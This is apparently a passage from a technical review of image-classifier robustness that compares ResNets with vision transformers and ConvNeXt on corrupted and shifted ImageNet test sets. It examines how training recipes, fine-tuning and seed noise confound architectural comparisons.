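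Effective robustness rose, peaked midway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Accuracy on both clean and shifted images kept rising throughout, even as the networks moved back towards the baseline. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, who found early stability in networks trained from scratch. They measured feature similarity in the shallow layers under corruption, while Andreassen and colleagues measured the whole network's accuracy under natural shifts, relative to a line.

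The peak was higher for larger networks and after pre-training on larger and more varied datasets. At its peak, the best pre-trained network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness to the end of fine-tuning, and none worked. In one, they kept training a ResNet-18 on images from ImageNet, its pre-training set, while it learned CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to only 63%, compared with 39% without those images, but it retained no more effective robustness.

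Even an additional stage of pre-training can reduce effective robustness. One network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned directly on CIFAR-10, while another was also trained on ordinary ImageNet in between. The second network's peak effective robustness was about one point lower, although the architecture and the final dataset were the same. Two pre-trained networks can therefore differ in effective robustness because one had more fine-tuning, so a comparison of their architectures needs to match the amount of fine-tuning too.

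## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S under matched recipes

Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S on ImageNet alone, measured the gap between them on corrupted images, and then improved the ResNet's recipe to see how much the gap would shrink. They concluded that the transformer's self-attention-like architecture is the key to its robustness and that other training choices have only "subtle effects". In their own results, the recipe had a larger effect than that, although DeiT-S stayed ahead of every ResNet-50 they trained.

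### The set-up

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 25 million | about 22 million |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | 0.0005, cosine decay |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.9 | 76.8 |

DeiT-S normally trains for 300 epochs with random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation. Bai and colleagues cut the schedule to 100 epochs, the convention for ResNets, and dropped all three techniques, expecting them to over-regularise such a short run.

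ResNet-50 and DeiT-S ended up within 0.1 points of each other on clean images, so their gap on corrupted images needs no correction for clean accuracy. But Bai and colleagues report one figure per network, with no repeated runs. Mintun and colleagues found a spread of up to 0.7 points between training runs, so a one-point difference between two networks trained once each could be chance, but a four-point difference almost certainly isn't.

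### How tuning the ResNet narrowed the gap

With the default recipes, ResNet-50 had a mean error of 57.9% on corrupted images and DeiT-S had 48.0%, a gap of 9.9 points. Bai and colleagues then trained the ResNet with the whole DeiT-S recipe. Its error fell to 55.6%, which narrowed the gap to 7.6 points.

They suspected that this recipe over-regularised the ResNet, so they looked for a better one by changing the learning rate schedule, then the optimiser, then the augmentation, keeping the best option each time. The table lists all the ResNet-50s they tested, from highest error to lowest. The last column is estimated from the line recovered from Taori and colleagues' data.

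| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean error (%) | Gap to DeiT-S | Effective robustness (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cosine decay | 76.4 | 59.3 | 11.3 | −4.4 |
| SGD, step decay (default) | 76.9 | 57.9 | 9.9 | −4.0 |
| SGD, cosine decay | 77.4 | 56.9 | 8.9 | −4.0 |
| SGD, cosine decay, RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 | 8.3 | −2.0 |
| AdamW, cosine decay, all three augmentations (DeiT-S recipe) | 76.3 | 55.6 | 7.6 | −0.5 |
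| SGD, cosine decay, Mixup, CutMix | 77.1 | 55.1 | 7.1 | −1.6 |
| SGD, cosine decay, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 | 6.0 | +0.9 |
| SGD, cosine decay, RandAugment, Mixup ("best") | 75.7 | 52.3 | 4.3 | +3.9 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | | +6.1 |

Cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, reduced the error by one point. AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT-S needs, raised the ResNet's error by 2.4 points without augmentation and by 1.6 points with all three augmentations. Copying the DeiT-S recipe gained so little partly because the optimiser offset some of the benefit from augmentation.

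The best combination was RandAugment with Mixup, which lowered the error by 4.6 points. Adding CutMix raised the error from 52.3% to 54.0%, while clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points. On the recovered line, that rise in clean accuracy should have lowered the error by about 1.3 points, so CutMix reduced effective robustness by about three points. Atienza's results and the 90-epoch results of Yang and colleagues also show higher clean accuracy with no benefit on ImageNet-C.

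In total, tuning reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 4.3, a cut of 57%. It also narrowed the accuracy gap on the other two test sets, from 4.7 points to 2.2 on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet and from 9.0 to 5.9 on ImageNet-A.

The best-recipe ResNet also has 1.1 points less clean accuracy than DeiT-S. On the recovered line, that difference corresponds to about two points of corrupted accuracy, which would leave a gap in effective robustness of 2.2 points. Someone choosing between the two trained networks would still face the full 4.3-point gap in corrupted accuracy as well as the gap in clean accuracy.

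The recipe search had biases in both directions. Bai and colleagues chose the "best" recipe by its results on the test sets, which slightly favors the ResNet. They also did not tune DeiT-S, although dropping CutMix might have helped it too. On the other hand, the search for the ResNet was short. Their ImageNet-C results include no ResNet trained with RandAugment alone or Mixup alone, though they did train such networks for a different test. Wightman and colleagues' 100-epoch recipe takes ResNet-50 to 78.1% clean accuracy, 2.4 points above the "best" network here, so a stronger ResNet was possible at this training length.

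### The same networks under attack

For adversarial attacks, Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the training recipe explains the whole gap. In one test, an attacker pastes small textured patches onto the image. The default ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, but the ResNet reached 52.4% when trained with CutMix and RandAugment. CutMix alone added 29.4 points, presumably because a pasted patch looks much like a CutMix image. However, it was the only augmentation that made the best recipe worse on ImageNet-C.

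In another test, they trained both networks on adversarially altered images. Under a strong attack, DeiT-S then had 40.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 32.3%. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU that transformers use raised its accuracy to 40.3% as well. This is a small architectural change unrelated to self-attention. Their experiments on corrupted images do not include this change.

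They also tried the reverse swap in adversarial training by training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe. Its clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 points, to 59.9%. They did not report results for this swap on corrupted images.

### The case for self-attention

Bai and colleagues base their argument on more than the remaining 4.3 points. They also varied network size, distilled each network into the other, built a hybrid and trained for longer.

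A smaller DeiT, with about 10 million parameters, also beat a ResNet-18 with about 12 million. DeiT-S beat a ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters, by 1.2 points on ImageNet-C. But that ResNet-101 used the recipe copied from DeiT-S, and on ResNet-50 the copied recipe was 3.3 points worse than the best one. The same improvement on ResNet-101 would put it ahead.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If a ResNet student could acquire a transformer teacher's robustness, it would be less plausible that this robustness depends on the architecture.

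| Student | Teacher | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.7 | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | none | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 49.3 |

All four networks used the DeiT-S recipe. Distillation closed less than a fifth of the 7.6-point gap between each student and its teacher, so each student's result stayed close to that of its own architecture. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the robustness comes from the transformer's design. This is decent evidence, but the students learn to match their teachers only on training images, and that agreement may not carry over to images with noise or blur. The distilled ResNet (54.2%) also did worse than the ResNet trained with the better recipe and no teacher (52.3%).

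For the hybrid, they fed the output of a late ResNet-18 block into the small DeiT, which gave a network of about 21 million parameters. Trained with the DeiT recipe, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. They show its ImageNet-C result only in a chart. If the baseline was the ResNet-50 with the copied recipe, as their description implies, the hybrid reached about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet. The best-recipe ResNet-50, which has no self-attention, scored 6.3% and 10.8%. So adding transformer blocks can help under one recipe, but the gain is no larger than the gain from improving the recipe.

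The 300-epoch runs are the strongest evidence. Here both families used the full DeiT recipe, including the ingredients that the short runs left out.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean error (%) | Effective robustness (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 50.3 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 | +1.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 | +4.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 | +1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 38.0 | +5.4 |

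DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 7.5 points, but Bai and colleagues call that comparison unfair because DeiT-S also had 1.8 points more clean accuracy. They therefore compared it with ResNet-101, which has nearly the same clean accuracy, and found a gap of 3.0 points. DeiT-B led ResNet-200 by 2.8 points. After correcting for clean accuracy, all three gaps are between 3.5 and 3.7 points. A gap this constant from 22 million to 86 million parameters is unlikely to be seed noise, and DeiT-S achieved it with far fewer parameters than ResNet-101.

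The weakness of this comparison is that these ResNets were trained with AdamW and CutMix, both of which had hurt ResNet-50 in the 100-epoch runs. Tuning the recipe improved ResNet-50 by 3.3 points in those runs, about the size of the gap that remains at 300 epochs. These data don't show whether a tuned recipe would close that gap, because Bai and colleagues did not train a ResNet with one for 300 epochs.

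Even if the gap remained after tuning, it could not be credited to self-attention in particular, because DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in other ways too. They use different activation functions and normalisation layers, and DeiT-S cuts the image into patches differently and keeps one resolution throughout. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, a direct reply from 2022, credits several of these other design choices. Isolating the effect of self-attention would require changing it and leaving the rest alone.

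### Turning convolutions into self-attention

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021), in *Transformed CNNs*, came closer to that experiment. They took trained ResNets and converted some of the convolutions into self-attention layers that start out behaving much like the convolutions they replace. The conversion is possible because self-attention can imitate a convolution. A 3×3 filter looks at nine positions, so nine attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) can each look at one of them.

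Each head decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ as follows:

$$A_{ij} = \big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,\text{softmax}\big(Q_i K_j^\top\big) + \sigma(\lambda)\,\text{softmax}\big(v^\top r_{ij}\big)$$

The term $Q_i K_j^\top$ measures how well the contents of the two positions match, while $v^\top r_{ij}$ depends only on their relative position. The function $\sigma$ turns the learned number $\lambda$ into the weight on position, which lies between 0 and 1. If that weight is 1 and each head focuses sharply on its own relative position, the layer is an ordinary convolution. d'Ascoli and colleagues start with $\lambda = 1$, which gives position about 73% of the weight, so that the layer can learn to attend by content. They converted only the last stage of each network, because self-attention requires too much computation at the high resolutions of the earlier stages, and then fine-tuned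 for 50 epochs.

| Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | After fine-tuning without self-attention (%) | After fine-tuning with self-attention (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy before (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy after, with self-attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-RS | 78.8 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet101-RS | 80.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| ResNet152-RS | 81.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
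| ResNet200-RS | 82.8 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| ResNet270-RS | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| ResNet350-RS | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 53.9 | 59.2 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 4.6 to 11.2 points. The converted ResNet-101 was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-200 on corrupted images (52.9% against 49.3%), despite slightly lower clean accuracy. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that self-attention improves robustness more than it improves classification.

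But besides changing the layers, the fine-tuning introduced AdamW, the DeiT augmentations, more stochastic depth and larger images, and it added 50 epochs. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the right control, the same network with the same fine-tuning but no self-attention, but they report only its clean accuracy. Self-attention added 0.3 to 0.6 points of clean accuracy over this control, and for the four smaller networks, most of the clean gain came from the fine-tuning alone. Without the control's accuracy on ImageNet-C, we can't tell how much of the robustness gain also came from the fine-tuning.

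The low starting point also inflates the largest gain. ResNet50-RS was trained on 160-pixel images but tested on ImageNet-C at 224 pixels, where it scored 36.8%. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison scored 46.1%, although its clean accuracy was two points lower.

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the gains were largest on low contrast, bad weather and blur, and suggest that self-attention helps to separate an object from its background. That may be true, but the augmentations could produce some of the same pattern. In Atienza's experiments, Mixup helped ResNet-50 most on contrast and frost, and Mixup is one of the DeiT augmentations. The converted networks also remained behind the pure transformer, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge. DeiT-S scored 55.4% on ImageNet-C at 79.9% clean accuracy, more than the converted ResNet-152 at 83.7%.

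I would therefore count this study as weak support for self-attention.

### The objection that the short recipe handicaps DeiT

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that cutting DeiT's schedule and removing its augmentation and regularisation brings it down to the level of the ResNet. Someone who wants the most robust network would never train it that way. The reduced recipe does handicap DeiT-S, since the full recipe lowers its mean error from 48.0% to 42.8% and raises its clean accuracy by 3.1 points. However, their criticism omits the 300-epoch runs, where DeiT had its usual recipe and the ResNets, if anything, were handicapped.

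They object to matching networks by parameter count because it is a poor guide to how much computation a network does. This matters less for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which need 4.1 billion and 4.6 billion operations per image, according to d'Ascoli and colleagues.

Pinto and colleagues compared four model families, each at its best, without changing any training recipe. They used released models, almost all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, from BiT (enlarged ResNets), ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. Pinto and colleagues left out DeiT because Swin did better.

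| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 46.0 |

ConvNeXt slightly outperforms Swin of the same size on everything except ImageNet-A at the large size, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. Pinto and colleagues based their conclusion of "no clear winner" mostly on other measures, namely how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy and how well its mistakes can be detected.

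The study did not test ImageNet-C. It found that a modern convolutional network can match transformers on natural shifts, but effective robustness on natural shifts is a poor predictor of corruption robustness, so the result can't be assumed to carry over. Comparing each family at its best helps in choosing a trained model, but it doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the recipe.

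They also fine-tuned networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. At test time they scrambled one half. Every network kept at least 95% accuracy when the photograph was scrambled but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digit was scrambled. The transformers relied on the digit, the easier half, just as the convolutional networks did, so self-attention does not by itself stop a network from taking shortcuts.

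Pinto and colleagues also found that switching the smallest BiT network to its recommended resizing and cropping of test images, without retraining, raised its clean accuracy from 74.0% to 80.1% and its ImageNet-A accuracy from 11.0% to 26.9%. (Their text gives 39.0%, but their table lists that figure for ImageNet-R.) They note that ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because ResNets get them wrong, which makes it a poor test for comparing ResNets with other models. Bai and colleagues' largest remaining gap, 5.9 points, is on ImageNet-A.

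### ConvNeXt on corrupted images

The ConvNeXt paper, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), includes ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt's training recipe has the same main ingredients as DeiT's: 300 epochs of AdamW with cosine decay, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and stochastic depth. The table adds the DeiT figures from *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. The last column uses the recovered line and the factor of 0.79, so it is only a rough guide.

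| Network | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Effective robustness (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, old recipe | convolutional | 76.1 | 76.7 | −5.2 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.2 | 62.0 | −4.2 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 79.9 | 54.6 | +4.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 82.1 | 53.2 | +0.7 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 83.4 | 54.4 | −3.4 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 81.8 | 48.5 | +5.1 |
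| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 83.8 | 46.8 | +1.8 |

ConvNeXt has a lower mCE than either transformer at both sizes. It leads Swin by 8.8 and 7.6 points, and DeiT by less than two. After the correction for clean accuracy, DeiT is ahead of ConvNeXt by three to four points, about as far as it was ahead of the ResNets in Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs.

DeiT and Swin both use self-attention, but Swin seems to lack whatever makes DeiT robust to corruptions. Their estimated effective robustness differs by more than eight points, about twice the gap between DeiT and ConvNeXt. We can therefore infer very little about a network's effective robustness from its use of self-attention.

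These comparisons call for caution because they use results from different papers. Yang and colleagues measured an mCE of 53.6 for a ConvNeXt-B with 84.0% clean accuracy, 6.8 points worse than the original figure at almost the same clean accuracy. Either the training recipes differed or the two groups processed the images differently. The discrepancy is nearly as large as the mCE gap between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

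*A ConvNet for the 2020s* includes a cleaner comparison. It describes a version of ConvNeXt with the same layout as a plain vision transformer, keeping one resolution throughout. At 22 million parameters, this version reaches 79.7% clean accuracy, and the transformer, trained with the DeiT recipe, reaches 79.8%. The two have nearly the same size and use nearly the same compute, and differ mainly in whether their blocks use convolution or self-attention. Comparing their corruption robustness could settle much of this question, but the paper has no ImageNet-C results for this version of ConvNeXt.

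### Later comparisons

Most later studies compare ready-made models, and few use ImageNet-C. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compares ConvNeXt and Swin in simulated scenes. Swin was slightly more robust when another object blocked the view, but ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy when half of the image was removed. Four older convolutional networks had lost half of their accuracy with about 10% of the image removed, so the difference between convolution and attention does not explain the earlier gap between ResNets and DeiTs on this test. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares a ConvNeXt-B with a DeiT3-B, a ViT-B trained with an improved recipe, at similar clean accuracy. The two performed similarly on a benchmark that sorts mistakes by cause, such as pose or lighting.

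Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, describe a unified training set-up for 58 models, but they trained only a handful themselves and used released weights for the rest. They did not use ImageNet-C. Their table also seems to mix models. For ConvNeXt, it lists 87.8% clean accuracy, which belongs to the largest version with extra pre-training data, alongside 35.8% on ImageNet-A, which is Pinto and colleagues' figure for a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone.

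No one seems to have published a rerun of the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S comparison on ImageNet-C in 2025 or 2026. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of the ways transformers fail, still relies on Bai and colleagues for its controlled comparison of the two families. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually changing images, includes a ResNet-152, a ViT-B/16, a DeiT-3-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B, which have comparable parameter counts but different training recipes. It scores them by relative corruption error against AlexNet, a metric that can favour weaker networks.

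The closest recent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that a ConvNeXt-B's mCE was 23.1 points lower than that of a ResNet-50 trained with an older recipe and 12.9 points lower than that of one trained with a newer recipe. On the recovered line, higher clean accuracy would account for about ten of those 12.9 points. The comparison is not matched, because ConvNeXt-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

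## Why one shared recipe can favour one network

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the whole DeiT-S recipe to make their comparison fairer, but the ResNet did better with a recipe chosen for it. A shared recipe removes one difference between two networks, but it may still favour the kind of network it was developed on.

### The best recipe for each network

Ideally, Wightman and colleagues argue, each architecture $\mathcal{A}$ would get the recipe $\mathcal{T}$ that gives it the highest accuracy $f$ (with $\mathcal{N}$ for measurement noise, as before):

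$$\mathcal{T}^\star(\mathcal{A}) = \arg\max_{\mathcal{T}} f(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{N})$$

Two architectures may not have the same best recipe $\mathcal{T}^\star$, so comparing them under one recipe "may implicitly favor one model over another". Nobody can find $\mathcal{T}^\star$ exactly, because that would mean trying every combination of settings.

Small changes to a good recipe can substantially lower accuracy. ResNet-50 reaches 79.85% clean accuracy with A2, the 300-epoch recipe that Wightman and colleagues developed for it, but only 78.24% if the learning rate is 0.002 instead of 0.005. That drop of 1.6 points is as large as ResNeXt-50's lead over ResNet-50 when each is trained with its original recipe.

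The best value of one setting also depends on the others. Stochastic depth at a rate of 0.05 raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 points in the 600-epoch recipe (A1) and lowered it by 0.5 points in the 100-epoch recipe (A3). Larger networks also need more regularisation. ResNet-152 reached 81.8% with A2 unchanged and 82.4% after Wightman and colleagues strengthened the recipe's RandAugment, Mixup and stochastic depth.

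### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under each other's recipes

To show how much the recipe matters, Wightman and colleagues searched hard for the recipe that gave ResNet-50 the highest clean accuracy and did the same for DeiT-S, using 300 epochs and the same batch size for both. The ResNet-50 recipe was A2 and the DeiT-S recipe was T2. They then trained both networks with both recipes.

| Test images | Recipe | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-S (%) | Lead of DeiT-S |
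|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A2 | 79.9 | 79.6 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | T2 | 79.2 | 80.4 | +1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | A2 | 67.9 | 68.1 | +0.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | T2 | 67.9 | 69.2 | +1.3 |

On the ordinary validation images, ResNet-50 wins under its own recipe and DeiT-S wins under its own. The recipe-architecture interaction is the amount by which the gap changes when the recipe changes. With $R$ for ResNet-50 and $D$ for DeiT-S, it is

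$$\big[f(D,\text{T2}) - f(R,\text{T2})\big] - \big[f(D,\text{A2}) - f(R,\text{A2})\big] = 1.2 - (-0.3) = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

On ImageNetV2, the interaction is 1.1 points, and DeiT-S leads under both recipes.

When architecture and recipe interact, there is more than one way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a paper introduces DeiT-S with T2 and compares it with a ResNet-50 trained with A2, and the new network leads by 0.5 points. If we retrain the ResNet with T2, the architecture gets credit for +1.2 points and the recipe for −0.7. If we retrain DeiT-S with A2 instead, the architecture gets −0.3 and the recipe +0.8. Both splits add up to 0.5, but the architecture's credit differs by 1.5 points between them, which is the size of the interaction.

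Averaging results across networks doesn't help much either. T2 raised DeiT-S's score by 0.8 points and lowered ResNet-50's by 0.7, so the recipes look almost equally good on average, even though each network does better with a different one.

Seed noise is small enough here for the interaction to be real. A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, among other things. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with A2 using 100 seeds, and its ImageNet accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If DeiT-S varies about as much, an interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so an interaction of 1.5 points is more than seven standard deviations. On ImageNetV2, which has a fifth as many images, the standard deviation over the same seeds was 0.23 points. By the same calculation,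 the interaction of 1.1 points there is a little more than two standard deviations.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the interaction. The ResNet's 79.9% came from a seed that scored 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds. Using the average instead shrinks its lead over DeiT-S under A2 from 0.3 points to about 0.1, which could easily be chance.

### Squeeze-and-excitation and other designs

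Wightman and colleagues also trained other architectures with A1, A2 and A3 without adapting the recipes. One was SE-ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel (the output of one filter) according to the content of the whole image. The table gives each network's lead over ResNet-50 in points of clean accuracy. The column of original recipes uses accuracies from each network's own published training, so the recipe differs between networks.

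| Network | Original recipes | A1 (600 epochs) | A2 (300 epochs) | A3 (100 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | +3.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| DeiT-S | +3.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | +1.0 | −3.4 | −3.0 | −5.1 |

Squeeze-and-excitation would appear to help slightly if both networks were trained with A2, and to hurt slightly if both were trained with A1. The gap between the networks shifts by 0.7 points from A2 to A1, roughly three times what seed noise would produce, so the recipes probably suit the two networks differently. The individual leads of 0.3 and 0.4 points are less certain.

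ResNet-50-D changes the first layers of ResNet-50 and the way it shrinks the image between stages. Its lead over ResNet-50 falls from 3.2 points to between 0.3 and 0.6 whenever both are trained with the same recipe, so most of the original gain came from training. Its designers had introduced label smoothing and Mixup along with the new layers.

A shared recipe can also understate what a network can do. DeiT-S trails ResNet-50 by 4.3 points under A3, but A3 trains for only 100 epochs on 160-pixel images, so the gap is weak evidence of how well DeiT-S can perform. EfficientNet-B0, which has a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters, gained nothing from A1 or A2, while ResNet-50 gained about four points. All three recipes came from work on ResNet-50, so they probably favour it.

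### Training, scaling and architecture in *Revisiting ResNets*

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, tried to separate the effects of training, scaling and architecture on clean accuracy. Scaling means enlarging a network by adding layers, widening the layers or feeding it larger images. They started with a ResNet-200 trained for 90 epochs and added one change at a time:

| Change | Gain (points) | Clean accuracy after the change (%) |
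|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-200, 90 epochs) | | 79.0 |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 epochs | −0.5 | 78.8 |
| Weight averaging | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Lower weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +0.7 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-D layers | +0.5 | 83.4 |

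Training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or about three quarters. This is good evidence that training can matter more than two popular architectural changes, but the exact share depends on the order in which the changes were made. For example, training for 350 epochs lowered accuracy through overfitting until regularisation was added, and dropout looked harmful until weight decay was reduced.

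Bello and colleagues checked the effect of weight decay separately on ResNet-50. With no other regularisation, lowering weight decay reduced accuracy on held-out images by 1.0 point. With RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout, it raised accuracy by 0.5 points. An additive study adds changes in only one order, so the gain from squeeze-and-excitation might not have been 0.7 points if they had added it to the 90-epoch network.

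Bello and colleagues found that adding layers worked best when a network could overfit, as in a long run, and that widening the layers worked better otherwise. They also found that earlier scaling rules, which came from small networks or very short runs, could fail with full-length training. When researchers enlarge a ResNet until it matches a transformer's clean accuracy, the best way to enlarge it therefore depends on the training recipe.

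Bello and colleagues chose their settings using a held-out 2% of the training images, not the validation images on which they reported results. This avoids mistaking a recipe that happened to suit the validation images for a real improvement.

### Seed noise on corrupted images

Changing only the random seed shifts accuracy much more on corrupted images than on clean ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a BiT network from the same checkpoint, which had been pre-trained on 300 million images. They tested both sets of models on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. Each cell below gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

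| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

On pixelation, ResNet-50's spread across seeds is more than 20 times its spread on clean images. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many networks that are equally good on ordinary images but behave differently on others. Seeds with higher clean accuracy were not reliably better on corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for all the correlations included zero. Correcting for clean accuracy therefore can't remove this noise, and an effective robustness of two or three points on one corruption could come from the seed.

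Averaging over 15 corruptions and five severities should reduce the spread between training runs, which was only 0.4 to 0.7 points on the whole of ImageNet-C for Mintun and colleagues' ResNet-50s with default augmentation or AugMix. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 eight times with their proposed method. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *Suppress and Diversify* calls this variance minimal, which is true only of clean accuracy. Every seed beat the 32.9% baseline, by between 1.3 and 4.7 points. Much of the spread comes from the best seed, and without it the standard deviation is 0.5 points.

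The best seed's lucky advantage seems not to carry over to new images, though researchers may be tempted to report that seed's result. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier finding that seeds which did better on one test set did no better on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a gap of about 0.5 points in clean ImageNet accuracy between the best and worst of 50 seeds, even though all the runs started from pre-trained networks.

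An interaction takes more runs to measure than a gap because it combines four results. If each combination of network and recipe has $n$ runs, with a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the standard deviation of the interaction is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. For $s$ between 0.4 and 0.7, this is 0.8 to 1.4 points with one run per combination and 0.4 to 0.6 points with five. With only one run per combination, an interaction as large as the one between A2 and T2 would be hard to distinguish from chance on ImageNet-C.

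### Interactions on corrupted images

The comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under A2 and T2 covers only clean accuracy and ImageNetV2. A version on ImageNet-C is hard to find, but some results from earlier sections fit the same design:

| Comparison | Measure | Lead under recipe 1 | Lead under recipe 2 | Interaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S over ResNet-50, with the DeiT recipe shortened to 100 epochs (1) and at its full 300 epochs (2) | mean error, ImageNet-C | 7.6 | 7.5 | −0.1 | Bai and colleagues |
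| ResNet-50 over MobileNetV2, with torchvision's older (1) and newer (2) recipes | mCE, ImageNet-C | 9.5 | 19.6 | +10.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| All-convolutional network over DenseNet, with standard training (1) and AugMix (2) | mean error, CIFAR-100-C | 2.9 | −3.1 | −6.0 | Hendrycks and colleagues |

DeiT-S's lead hardly changed between the two training lengths, but both recipes came from work on transformers. Since Bai and colleagues searched for a better recipe only for the ResNet, we don't know how DeiT-S would do with the recipe that suited the ResNet best. The other two interactions are probably too large to be seed noise. MobileNetV2 is a very small network, so it probably gained little from the extra regularisation in the newer recipe.

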